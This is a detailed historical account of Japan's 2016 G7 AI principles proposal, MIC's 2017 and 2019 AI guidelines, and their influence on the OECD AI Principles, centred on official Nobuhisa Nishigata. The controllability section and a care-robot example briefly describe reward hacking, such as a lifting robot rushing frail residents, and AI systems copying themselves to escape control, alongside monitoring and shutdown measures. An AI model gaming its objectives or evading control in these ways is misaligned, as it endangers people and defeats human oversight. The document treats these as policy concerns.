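# Nobuhisa Nishigata and Japan's early AI principles, 2016 to 2023

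## Nishigata and the 2016 proposal at Takamatsu

Nobuhisa Nishigata is an official at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications. From 2017 to 2021 he worked on AI policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that draws up common policy standards. During that time the OECD wrote its AI Principles, which its Council adopted in May 2019.

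In April 2016, the year before Nishigata went to the OECD, Sanae Takaichi, then MIC's minister, asked the other Group of Seven (G7) governments to begin discussing common principles for developing AI. She made the request at a meeting of G7 information and communications technology (ICT) ministers in Takamatsu, where Japan also circulated a tentative list of eight principles. In 2023 Nishigata publicly traced the OECD's principles back to this meeting, but whether he had any part in it is much harder to establish.

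### Nishigata's career before 2017

Nishigata's biography on the OECD's AI website, *Nobuhisa Nishigata*, has one sentence on his years at MIC before 2017. He held "a wide range of senior functions", including work on telecommunications and broadcasting regulation and on Japan's ICT strategies. The biography in his 2023 slides, *Greetings from Hosting Government*, has almost the same wording. Both list an MBA from the Drucker School of Management at Claremont Graduate University and a bachelor's degree in agriculture from the University of Tokyo. Neither gives a date or job title for any post before 2017 or mentions Takamatsu. "ICT strategies" could include the G7 proposal, but the phrase doesn't establish that he worked on it.

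The attendance records don't show whether Nishigata was at Takamatsu. The list of attendees in MIC's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) includes only ministers and heads of delegation. Kagawa Prefecture's summary of results, *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の開催結果* (2016), gives a count of about 100 Japanese government staff and a timetable with two sessions for senior officials on 28 April, the day before the ministers met, but no names for either. Only about 20 people from Japan took part in the ministerial, according to Kagawa Prefecture's *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合における取組み* (2016). Nishigata may have been in either group, or may have been working in an unrelated job in Tokyo.

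No public staff list, article or interview found so far gives Nishigata's post in April 2016. Both biographies spell his name only in Roman letters, which makes it hard to match him reliably to Japanese personnel notices. MIC's press release on the meeting listed the International Policy Division of the Global ICT Strategy Bureau as its contact, but neither biography connects him to that division. His 2023 slides included photographs of the Takamatsu meeting, but these don't establish that he helped draft the proposal. On present evidence, the 2016 proposal can be attributed to MIC and Takaichi, but Nishigata's role in it, if any, is unknown.

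### The ministry and the meeting

MIC has an unusually mixed set of duties. A later minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, listed elections, firefighting, the post, official statistics and support for local economies alongside broadcasting and communications in his *2024 MIC Minister's New Year's Greeting*. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose minister also came to Takamatsu, handles industrial policy. MIC approached AI as a telecommunications ministry would. It focused on "AI networking", its term for connecting AI systems to one another and to other systems over networks, and wrote its eight principles for such systems.

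The G7 is a forum with no founding treaty or court. Kagawa Prefecture's *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の概要について*, a briefing for local readers, describes the summit as a free exchange of views around one table, through which the leaders build consensus. The Takamatsu meeting was one of several ministerial meetings attached to the Ise-Shima summit of 26 and 27 May 2016. Ministers at these meetings can publish a declaration, promise to share information, and refer a subject to the next presidency or to a body such as the OECD. They cannot make laws for one another, and nothing they sign binds companies, so a minister who wanted international rules for AI could at most hope to start a process.

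The G7's ICT ministers had not met for 21 years, so Takaichi had no recent meeting to build on and no guarantee of another. The G7's Joint Declaration (2016) recorded Italy's intention to convene the ministers again in 2017, but they committed to follow-up only "at the Presidency's discretion".

### From study group to proposal

MIC had begun work on the subject in 2015 with a study group. In February 2016 it convened a larger expert body, the Conference on Networking among AIs, which published an interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the ministers met. This was early for Japan too. In a table of Japan's AI policy, Ichikawa (2025) dates the first period from 2015 and lists MIC's draft principles under April 2016, eleven months before the national AI Technology Strategy. The other entries from those first years are research centres opened at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial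 Science and Technology in April 2015 and at the research institute Riken in April 2016. A timeline in slides from Japan AISI (2025), the country's AI Safety Institute, also begins with a MIC study group and the G7 proposal.

On 15 April, the day of the interim report, The Japan Times cited unnamed sources as saying that Takaichi would present eight principles and call for deeper discussion involving international organisations such as the OECD. The newspaper mentioned the recent victory of Google's program AlphaGo over a Go grandmaster as a sign of how far the technology had come. The government also planned to show the G7 an estimate that AI would bring Japan about 121 trillion yen (roughly 1.1 trillion dollars at the time) by 2045. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a report from Tokyo published on 16 April, attributed the figure to MIC's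 expert panel.

Some of what these reports described was not in the paper that Japan circulated. The Nation described international rules with which developers "will have to comply", and a requirement that people be able to stop a runaway program in an emergency and correct its "wrong trains of thought". The Japan Times expected an appeal for collaboration and fair competition among AI companies, and a discussion of copyright in works made by AI. The circulated list includes a general principle of human control but doesn't mention emergency stops, competition or copyright. The public record doesn't show whether MIC trimmed its text in the last two weeks or the reporters were working from the panel's wider discussions.

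### The eight principles

Japan's paper was a single page, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. Its eight principles, restated as duties of a developer, are these:

1. Transparency: make it possible to explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
2. User assistance: take care that the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to make choices.
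3. Controllability: ensure that humans can control the system.
4. Security: ensure that the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. Privacy: take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in the course of research and development.
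8. Accountability: be accountable to users and other stakeholders.

The first six principles are about the system, and the last two are about the conduct of the people building it. MIC wrote "ensuring" for transparency, controllability and security, but "giving consideration" for user assistance, safety and privacy. Taken literally, this wording would require developers to guarantee human control but only to bear physical safety in mind. That may overinterpret the English, since the paper reads like a translation. Each principle is one line long. MIC gave no test for whether a system was transparent or controllable enough, and named nobody to do the checking. None of the principles covers fairness or discrimination.

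Alongside the list, MIC made a modest request that the G7 "begin discussions and considerations toward formulating an international guideline", using the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as a reference. OECD guidelines are soft law, which governments expect one another to follow but no court or regulator enforces. The proposed AI guideline was likewise meant to be a framework that people doing research and development would take into account.

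Takaichi made her case on 29 April, the first day. The fullest description of it is in *Towards AI Network Society*, a set of slides for an international audience by Yukiko Tsuchiya (2018), a MIC official. By Tsuchiya's account, Japan distributed the eight principles before Takaichi spoke. Takaichi then proposed that the G7 countries lead international discussions toward guidelines that would form a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework".

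Takaichi very likely meant something non-binding at the time. That reading fits the 2016 paper's OECD model and mild request, and the only source that suggests otherwise is The Nation's advance report of compulsory rules. Tsuchiya's phrase could still be a later interpretation, since it appears in neither the 2016 paper nor the transcript of the closing press conference. Tsuchiya was writing two years after the event, when MIC had already described its 2017 draft guidelines as non-binding soft law.

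At the press conference on 30 April, she described the plan more broadly, calling on the G7 to work with the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and others to assess AI's effects on economy and society and "to develop AI development principles", according to MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). She added that industry, government and academia should all join the debate. In answer to a question, she said Japan, Germany and the OECD were leading the assessment.

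### What the G7 accepted

At Takamatsu, the ministers adopted a Charter for the Digitally Connected World, the Joint Declaration, and an annex to the declaration called *G7 Opportunities for Collaboration*. The eight principles were not among the adopted texts. MIC's list of the meeting's documents, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, includes Japan's AI paper after the three adopted texts, labeled "Distributed material".

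The Charter's basic principles are about the internet. MIC outlined them in a Japanese summary of the meeting, *G7香川・高松情報通信大臣会合 開催結果* (2016): protecting human rights in cyberspace, keeping information flowing freely, involving all stakeholders in policy, and widening connectivity and inclusion. The Joint Declaration mentions AI once, in paragraph 27, in a list of emerging technologies that includes the Internet of Things, big data analytics, 5G and robotics. In that paragraph, the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research on such technologies and planned to take the "broader societal and economic implications" into account in their policies while remaining technology neutral. A government could agree to all of this without taking a view on whether AI needed its own principles.

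The only clear trace of Japan's proposal is in the G7's annex (2016), a list of projects on which individual members "welcome" cooperation. Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed joint study of services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. The study would "discuss and share information on possible principles in development of networked AI". Other entries in the annex range from 5G research to the digitisation of cultural heritage. Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the European Union did not put their names to the AI item, although the annex encouraged all members to consider joining its projects.

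The closing press conference also suggests that AI mattered less to the other delegations than to Japan. Seven other heads of delegation gave opening remarks after Takaichi, and none of them mentioned AI. They spoke about data flows, internet access, standards and the goal of bringing 1.5 billion more people online by 2020. Takaichi returned to AI when a reporter from the broadcaster NHK asked about the meeting's main outcome, but no other delegate spoke of it until a Kyodo News reporter asked the British minister, Edward Vaizey, what he thought of Japan's eight rules. Vaizey called Japan's approach "very sensible", said the meeting had pushed AI up his own government's agenda, and offered to work with Japan on "refining these principles". This was real support from a government that had not joined the annex item, though the word "refining" suggests that he saw the principles as a draft.

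Early accounts of the outcome were cautious. On the evening of the first day, Takaichi said that she had been "generally supported in calling for further discussion", according to The Japan Times. MIC's press release of 30 April, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), is more cautious. It says that the ministers "agreed" when describing cooperation over the Internet of Things, data localisation and criminal uses of ICT, but on AI it says that "Japan proposed". The ministry's Japanese summary, dated May, goes further and records that the other countries supported (賛同) a joint analysis of AI networking's effects and a start to discussing development principles.

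Takaichi made a stronger claim in her greeting for January 2017, which New Breeze (2017) carried in English. She wrote that Japan had proposed "a set of principles for AI development that were accepted following international discussions". The greeting also ran in Japanese, as *平成29年総務大臣年頭所感* (2017), so the translation may have influenced the word "accepted". But the English sentence implies that the G7 accepted the principles themselves, and none of the documents from Takamatsu supports this.

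MIC's own report to the G7 from later that year is also hard to reconcile with it. The *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, which Japan wrote as the 2016 presidency, lists the development principles under "further challenges". According to the report, Japan "and some G7 members" were planning to promote discussion of the principles, and the G7 "could lead discussions in 2017". If the governments had already accepted the principles in 2016, they would have had less need to plan a discussion of whether and how to frame them. When the ministers met again in Turin in September 2017, they referred in an annex, which Tsuchiya quotes, to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu". This description of the outcome deserves the most weight because it came from the G7 collectively and not from Japan, which had made the proposal.

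In her 2018 summary, Tsuchiya wrote of Takaichi, "The participating countries agreed to her proposal." On the same slide she had defined that proposal as one for the G7 to lead international discussions, and had put the eight principles in a footnote as a separate, tentative document. Read with the footnote, her statement matches the records of April and May 2016, but a reader who missed it could easily think that seven governments had agreed to eight principles. MIC's most recent wording avoids this problem. *人間とAIの健全な協働に向けて*, a section of its 2026 White Paper, describes the eight principles as having been "presented" (示された) in 2016.

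## What the 2017 and 2019 guidelines say

Six months after the Takamatsu meeting, MIC reorganised its panel of AI experts as the Conference toward AI Network Society. The Conference's main job was to turn eight one-line principles into a text that other governments could discuss. It published two sets of non-binding guidelines: the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for developers in July 2017 and the AI Utilization Guidelines for users in August 2019.

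### The Conference toward AI Network Society

The Conference first met on 31 October 2016. Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. An overview of the Conference's draft report, *報告書2017（案）* (June 2017), lists 34 members and four advisers. Most were academics, but the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Microsoft Japan and a policy director from Google also had seats. A subcommittee under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University did most of the drafting. Its members included four practising lawyers and the head of an internet users' association. MIC's first study group on the subject, in 2015, had only 12 members and no lawyers, according to the legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka in *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018).

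Nishigata is not on the June 2017 membership lists, but he could still have worked on the Conference's staff. The lists identify observers only by organisation, and MIC's issues paper of December 2016 identifies the secretariat only as an office.

That office was the research department of MIC's Institute for Information and Communications Policy. Kozuka takes this as a sign of the Conference's informal standing. Japanese ministries usually refer important policy to statutory councils, and the Conference was not one. It was therefore freer to discuss driverless cars and medicine, which other ministries oversee, but those ministries had no particular reason to adopt its conclusions.

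MIC invited public comments on the main issues from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017. In March it held a two-day international forum with participants including Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. MIC invited comments again after the draft report in June. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced the final report, with the guidelines attached, on 28 July. The guidelines kept the word "draft" in their title because MIC meant them as a basis for talks at the G7 and the OECD.

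### Which systems and which developers

The stated aim of the 2017 draft is to protect users and stop risks from spreading, to help create a "Wisdom Network Society" in which people live in harmony with AI networks. Kozuka calls this vision too abstract, and perhaps too idealistic, for a policy goal.

"AI" in the draft covers both AI software and AI systems. AI software is software that can change its own outputs or programs during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. An AI system is any system that includes AI software, such as a robot or a cloud service. According to the full draft report, the Conference chose self-change as the defining feature because a developer may be unable to foresee or contain the resulting risks. Read literally, the definition might exclude a model that a company trains once and then freezes. The Conference probably didn't intend this, since it gave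 machine-learning software as its example and said it mainly had in mind the specialised AI of the time.

The principles apply to AI systems that can connect to a network. The Conference reasoned that only these systems create a strong need for shared international guidance, because the harm they cause can cross borders at once, while harm from an isolated machine probably won't. This limit on scope draws on AI networking, the idea MIC started from in 2016.

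A "developer" is anyone who does research and development on AI systems, including a company that offers its own system as an online service. A company that runs a service on somebody else's system counts as a user. If it builds a new system around that one, it is a developer towards its own customers and a user towards its supplier.

The draft exempts research inside a laboratory or an adequately secured sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The guidelines apply once development continues over an open network connection. The Conference based the exemption on academic freedom and the smaller effect of such research on society. It added sandboxes after commenters pointed out that much AI research already took place in the cloud. Another commenter objected that university laboratories couldn't afford complete isolation. In its draft replies, the Conference said that the guidelines did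 not restrict connected research, and that a secure sandbox would qualify for the exemption even if researchers reached it over a network.

### From eight principles to nine

The Conference kept all eight of the 2016 principles and added collaboration. It also reordered them and changed several of the verbs.

| Principle | 2016 list | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Absent | Pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together |
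| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure human control | Pay attention to controllability |
| Safety | Take care not to endanger life or body | Take care not to harm life, body or property through moving parts or other devices |
| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
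| Privacy | Take care not to infringe privacy | Same |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Same |
| User assistance | Take care to help users and offer them choices | Nearly the same |
| Accountability | Be accountable to users and others | Make efforts to be accountable |

The Conference deliberately dropped the word "ensure", which had seemed to guarantee human control. From 2017, developers only had to pay attention to controllability, transparency and security. After the first round of comments, the Conference had decided that the principles would be points for developers to bear in mind rather than standards to comply with. Developers would then explain to users how they had dealt with these points.

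In other ways the 2017 text is more demanding than the 2016 list, because each principle now has a commentary. Under the ethics principle, developers should now take steps against unfair discrimination resulting from prejudice in the training data, and the commentary on controllability adds emergency stops.

The December 2016 issues paper already included collaboration as a tentative heading. Developers should share information, follow international standards, standardise data formats, open up their interfaces, and license essential patents on fair terms. Much of this would also suit a guideline on telephone networks, but the principle has a safety purpose too. If several companies' systems interact, their separate precautions need to work together, and a system that is harmless alone may cause trouble once it exchanges data with others.

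### Controllability, safety and transparency

The 2017 commentary on controllability names two ways a system could depart from its developers' wishes. One is "reward hacking", in which a system formally achieves the goal its developers gave it by acting against their real intentions. The other is unintended behaviour that emerges as the system learns in use. In its replies to comments, the Conference also had in mind AI systems that copy themselves and escape control.

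Developers should test for such risks in advance by verification, which checks that a system is formally consistent, and validation, which checks that it is sound in substance. After release, a human or a trustworthy second AI should supervise the system by monitoring it and issuing warnings. If something goes wrong, the possible responses are to shut the system down, disconnect it from the network or repair it. These measures apply only as far as the technology allows.

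For safety, the commentary again recommends verification and validation, and adds two kinds of protection used in engineering. "Intrinsic safety" means removing the source of danger, for instance by reducing the kinetic energy of a robot's moving parts. "Functional safety" means adding a control device, such as automatic braking. If a system makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies or property, its developers should also explain the thinking behind the design to users and others.

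Transparency concerns the system's inputs, outputs and judgments. On Kozuka's strict reading, a developer is not excused when a system learns something harmful after the initial coding, and must make it possible to verify afterwards how the system learned. In practice, this would require some record of what the system took in and how it changed. The Conference is milder in its own summary, asking for attention to verification and explanation only within a reasonable range, given the technology and its use. It adds that the principle is not meant to require disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data, and that privacy and trade secrets should be considered.

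One commenter asked whether deep learning, often described as a black box, could satisfy the transparency principle if researchers knew the system's inputs and how they had trained it. The replies to the first round of comments set a somewhat different test. A developer has paid enough attention to transparency if it can verify the inputs and outputs, can explain the results, and is ready to account for them to users. Knowing how a system was trained is not by itself enough to explain its results.

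### A care robot under the 2017 draft

Suppose a company makes a robot that lifts nursing-home residents out of bed. The robot adjusts its speed and grip to each resident, keeps learning after it is sold, and sends data to the company over the internet. It is clearly an AI system under the draft guidelines, but they do not apply until development moves from a closed laboratory, where the company trains the robot on dummies, to an open network.

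Before selling the robot, the company should look for reward hacking. If the software scores the robot on completed lifts, the robot might learn to rush frail residents. The company should also examine how far the robot's grip could drift over months of learning in a home where, say, most residents are heavy. It could limit the motors' force so that even a badly chosen grip can't break an arm, and add an automatic brake.

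Once the robot is in use, care staff or a second AI should watch it and be able to intervene. The type of intervention matters, because a robot that switches off halfway through a lift could drop the resident. One commenter argued more generally that nobody knew whether AI could be stopped safely, so the controllability principle was unrealistic. The Conference did not dispute the difficulty, but replied that a developer should do what the technology allows and be open about the limits of its control.

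If the robot injures someone, the company should be able to reconstruct which inputs and which learned changes led to the movement, though it doesn't have to publish its code. It should already have told the home that the robot's behaviour might change, and given staff easy-to-use controls. Before the sale, it should also have assessed how the recordings the robot sends back could affect residents' privacy.

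The draft leaves the hardest practical questions open: how much testing is enough, who checks whether the company did any, and who would compensate the resident. Kozuka thinks the drafters deliberately left out liability to avoid prejudging the legal standards.

### Objections from developers

Commenters on the draft argued that parts of it were premature because general-purpose AI, meaning a system with roughly human breadth, had no clear path to development. One commenter warned that including it could restrict the freedom of research. The Conference kept it in, replying that experts disagreed about when such systems would arrive and that the boundary between specialised and general AI was hard to draw. It also added a sentence saying that discussion of the definition should continue. Later events support the Conference's position more than the commenter's, because general-purpose models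 became the main subject of AI policy within about six years.

Other commenters objected to the burden the guidelines would impose. Some wanted researchers to be treated separately or exempted, but the Conference refused because research and development had become too intertwined to separate. Others said that the maker of a piece of AI software could not guarantee the safety of everything built with it. The Conference accepted this point and directed the principles at whole systems instead. It also wrote into the draft's basic philosophies that the guidelines should remain technologically neutral and avoid burdening developers excessively.

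Its general answer was that the guidelines bound nobody, which was true but did not fully resolve the objection. Kozuka points out that a lawyer might see possible liability when a developer neglects the recommended testing. He also suggests that developers might use the guidelines as a "safe harbour", meaning that compliance would at least help to show good faith. Developers therefore had some reason to care about the guidelines' wording, even though they were not binding.

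The Conference made its largest concession on enforcement. The consultation paper had suggested a certification scheme, in which a neutral body would assess AI against the principles using information that developers volunteered. Critics said this would discourage free development. The Conference deleted the item, saying it wanted to avoid the impression that certification would be compulsory. It also rejected a "white list" of approved ways to satisfy each principle, saying the technology was moving too fast. It left it to standards bodies to publish recommended models.

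A report that the Tokyo machine-learning company Preferred Networks left the Conference in protest remains unconfirmed. The company is missing from the June 2017 lists, but it could have left before then or never joined. Its documented criticism is in a paper it submitted to a different body, the Cabinet Office's council on social principles for AI. Preferred Networks (2018) argued that "artificial intelligence" has several meanings, and that a discussion must specify which kind of information-processing system it concerns because the answers depend on it. The same argument applies to MIC's broad definition, but it is not evidence that the company left the Conference in protest. Preferred Networks' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names the AI Guidelines for Business, the successor to MIC's texts, as one basis for classifying the company's risks.

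### From developers to users

The 2017 definition of AI made a second set of guidelines almost necessary, because the developer of a system that keeps changing after sale cannot manage every risk in advance, and the people who operate it affect what it learns. Commenters had made this point in the first consultation, and the 2017 report called for work on guidance for users. MIC dates the Draft AI Utilization Principles to July 2018 and the finished AI Utilization Guidelines to August 2019.

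The 2019 guidelines have ten principles: proper utilization, data quality, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, human dignity and individual autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. Proper utilization and data quality reflect the change of audience, since users decide what to use a system for and often supply the data it keeps learning from. Fairness, which was a point in the commentary on ethics in 2017, became a separate principle. Controllability and user assistance are no longer headings.

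"User" is a broad term here. Some commenters in 2017 wanted the guidance to address only businesses. The 2019 text distinguishes business users from consumers, but it is aimed especially at business users and at "AI service providers", who offer AI services to others, according to *AI UTILISATION GUIDELINES*, a summary in the OECD's policy database. The nursing home in the earlier example would be a business user. A leasing company that operated the robot's online service for many homes would be a service provider. Both would now have reason to ask what the robot was learning from the residents, which in 2017 was mainly the manufacturer's responsibility.

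The legal status stayed the same. Replying to comments on the 2019 draft report, MIC pointed to a footnote explaining that the guidelines, unlike a statute, were not meant to be applied to the letter. But the stated purpose changed somewhat. The 2017 draft was a basis for international discussion, while the 2019 guidelines also aimed to build trust in AI so that more people and firms would adopt it.

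### The AI Guidelines for Business

By 2022 Japanese companies had several overlapping documents to consult. The Cabinet Office had issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, between MIC's two sets of guidelines. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) then published its own guidelines on putting AI principles into practice, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022. Kozuka had already described the need to reconcile MIC's work with the Cabinet Office's in 2018.

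MIC and METI merged their three guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business. They published a draft in December 2023, took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and issued version 1.0 that April. Their slides on the draft (MIC and METI, 2024) present it as an update of existing work and begin its history with the Takamatsu meeting. A METI timeline by Yusuke Iino (2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, begins with July 2017 instead. Both call the 2017 text "AI開発ガイドライン" (AI development guidelines), without the word "draft", so a reader could think that a paper meant for international discussion was settled domestic guidance.

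The merged guidelines have separate material for developers, providers and users. MIC had earlier split its guidance between developers and users, so the service providers of 2019 now form their own group. The common principles include safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability from 2017, and fairness from 2019. Collaboration and controllability no longer have their own headings. Compliance is still voluntary. METI's Shiho Nagano (2025) says the guidelines are meant to help businesses recognise risks and act on them voluntarily, with precautions proportionate to the size and likelihood of the risk. She also calls the text a "living document", which recalls the 2017 commitment to constant review.

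The ministries issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The marked-up appendix to version 1.2 is a revision of the existing text and keeps its section on AI's benefits and risks. The Conference held its 32nd meeting on 12 March 2026, jointly with another MIC panel and with Sudoh still as chair, according to MIC's minutes.

For that meeting, MIC and METI (2026) summarised what panel members and businesses wanted from the update. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and "physical AI", which includes robots, had created risks that needed more specific advice. Some members questioned whether the division of roles still matched how companies worked. Others worried that the document had grown too long for small firms and local governments, or asked for clearer use of ambiguous terms such as "learning", on which the Conference had based its 2017 definition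 of AI.

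## How the proposal reached the OECD, 2017 to 2019

The OECD Council adopted its AI Principles three years after the Takamatsu meeting. There is good evidence that Japan helped start the OECD's work on AI, but much less evidence that the wording of the principles came from MIC's drafts.

### Turin and Paris in 2017

When the G7's ICT and industry ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they gave AI its own annex, *G7 Multistakeholder Exchange on Human Centric AI for Our Societies*. The G7 (2017) traced the debate back to Takamatsu and named MIC's guidelines, which were then two months old. The annex, a little oddly, gives the guidelines as an example of "national and international events" held to exchange views. The ministers did not endorse any of the nine principles and said that more discussion was needed.

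The annex ends with the hope of further cooperation on AI "supported by the OECD". That phrase was probably the most useful one in the annex for MIC, because the OECD, unlike the G7, has permanent staff and a procedure for turning discussion into a formal recommendation.

By then the OECD had already begun work on AI, holding a Technology Foresight Forum on the subject in November 2016, seven months after the Takamatsu meeting. Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the OECD, described the origins of this work at a panel in Berlin in November 2019. According to the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she said that it began after the 2016 G7 meeting and that Japan had encouraged the OECD "to conduct analysis on AI and to organize events". The events led to a fairly broad consensus that governments needed high-level principles.

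One of these events was a conference in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Tsuchiya describes it as an OECD conference "with MIC". Makiko Yamada, a MIC vice-minister on the Berlin panel, listed it among the OECD activities that Japan had supported, and said more than 300 experts and policymakers took part. Neither says how much MIC paid or whether it helped set the programme.

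Yamada also told the Berlin audience that she had been in charge of the 2016 G7 discussion. The panel's moderator, Yoichi Iida of MIC, had chaired the G7's ICT working group that year, according to Informa's speaker profile *Yoichi Iida* (2025). Both therefore have a documented role in the Takamatsu process, but Nishigata does not.

### The expert group

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group, known as AIGO, to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC). The group met three more times by February 2019.

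The OECD lists 55 members of the group, which was chaired by Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister. They came from governments, companies such as IBM and Microsoft, trade unions, universities and civil society. Japan's two members, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, had led the work on MIC's 2017 draft, so they could bring its ideas directly to the OECD. The OECD also thanks Kentaro Kotsuki, the head of the MIC research department that had served as the Conference's secretariat, for contributing.

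They were still a small part of a large group. AIGO had two subgroups, one on what AI is and one on the lifecycle of an AI system, and both subjects became central to its final paper. The four subgroup moderators came from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France.

### Nishigata's work at the OECD

Nishigata joined the OECD in 2017 as an economist and policy analyst on AI. His biographies describe him as "engaged" in scoping and developing the principles and in creating the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website on AI policy, but they don't specify how much of this work he did. Neither he nor Perset is on the AIGO list, apparently because it covers outside experts and not OECD staff.

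The clearest contemporary record of his work is a presentation to a network of parliamentarians on 10 October 2018, two weeks after AIGO's first meeting. In *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Perset and Nishigata (2018) described three projects: a book on AI in society, the observatory, and the scoping of principles. Their slides still had a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI". They sorted the possible principles into three groups. General principles included inclusive growth, well-being, human values, transparency and accountability. Operational principles covered the design, development and operation of AI. The third group covered government policy, such as access to data and international cooperation.

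These headings already look a lot like the final text. The general principles became the core of the OECD's five principles, and the policy group became five recommendations to governments. The slides don't show who proposed the headings. Their history of the OECD's work starts with the November 2016 forum and leaves out Takamatsu and MIC's drafts. A short talk for parliamentarians may simply have had no room for them.

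*Artificial Intelligence in Society* came out in June 2019. Its acknowledgements give Nishigata his most specific credit, listing him as one of three core authors with Perset and Aranda. Perset was also responsible for editing and coordination. The acknowledgements thank MIC for supporting the project but originally called it the "Ministry for Information and Communications", an error the OECD corrected in *Corrigendum Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019).

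In October 2018 Perset and Nishigata expected to launch the observatory in 2019, but it opened in February 2020. It was meant to help governments put the principles into practice by combining guidance, analysis and data with a database of national policies. Perset said in Berlin in November 2019 that the database already held more than 270 policy initiatives and that over 47 countries were contributing.

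Neither biography indicates whether MIC had seconded Nishigata to the OECD, that is, lent him while he remained its employee. This matters to the question of Japanese influence. He worked at MIC before and after his time at the OECD, and other officials have followed a similar path. Hokuto Nakagawa was a policy analyst at the OECD from August 2021 to July 2024, between two MIC posts, according to MIC's recruitment brochure. He describes himself as having served there as an international civil servant. Kasumi Sugimoto also worked at MIC before joining the OECD's AI unit, according to the OECD's *Kasumi Sugimoto*. A secondment is therefore plausible in Nishigata's case but unconfirmed, and his nationality and career alone don't show that he was representing Japan's position.

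### Adoption by the OECD and the G20

The committee used AIGO's output to develop a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, according to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two members in AIGO, likewise says that the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles. Member governments therefore had a further chance to change the wording after AIGO's experts had finished.

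The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, with the support of all 36 members at the time and six other countries. Like MIC's guidelines, it is soft law, but many governments had agreed to it. As of December 2023, the OECD had 38 members, and eight non-members had also signed up, according to the OECD's (2024) report to the Council.

As G20 president in 2019, Japan won wider support for the AI principles that the OECD had already finished. The G20 includes China, India and other large economies outside the OECD. Iida chaired its digital economy task force, and in June its leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles at their summit in Osaka. When Perset called these "similar" to the OECD's, Iida replied, "Actually, they are identical," and said the G20 owed the achievement fully to the OECD.

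### Comparing the texts

In Berlin, Yamada showed the eight principles of 2016 beside the OECD's and called Japan's list "not bad for the first trial". The 2017 draft is a better comparison because it was MIC's more developed text.

| Idea | MIC's 2017 draft | OECD text of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Separate principle | Transparency and explainability |
| Safety and security | Two principles | Robustness, security and safety |
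| Accountability | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Privacy | Separate principle | Part of human-centred values and fairness |
| Dignity and non-discrimination | Ethics principle and its commentary | Part of human-centred values and fairness |
| Controllability | Separate principle | No separate principle |
| Collaboration between systems | Separate principle | Absent |
| User assistance | Separate principle | Absent |
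| Inclusive growth and sustainable development | No principle | First principle |
| Advice to governments | No separate set | Five recommendations |

Most of the 2017 draft has some counterpart in the OECD text, except the ideas that came most directly from MIC's interest in telecommunications. The OECD did not adopt AI networking as its framework or ask developers to make their systems work together. User assistance also has no direct equivalent. Perset and Nishigata's slides listed the ability to challenge a result as part of transparency, but that protects people affected by a decision, who may not be the system's users.

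MIC addressed developers and users in separate documents, while the OECD applied one set of principles to all "AI actors" according to their roles. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, an AIGO member, said in Berlin that the group's recognition of everyone who deploys, operates or maintains a system was "really unique".

The principle of inclusive growth probably came from the OECD itself. Perset and Nishigata's slides placed AI within Going Digital, an OECD policy framework meant to contribute to a strategy for "Growth and Well-Being". MIC hoped AI would bring economic benefits, but it had not asked developers to pursue them as a principle.

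Later revisions brought the OECD text closer to the 2017 draft in two respects. In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system, partly to reflect that some systems continue to evolve after deployment. Six years earlier, MIC had defined AI by its ability to change itself. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to safely override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The 2017 commentary on controllability contained similar advice on shutdown and repair.

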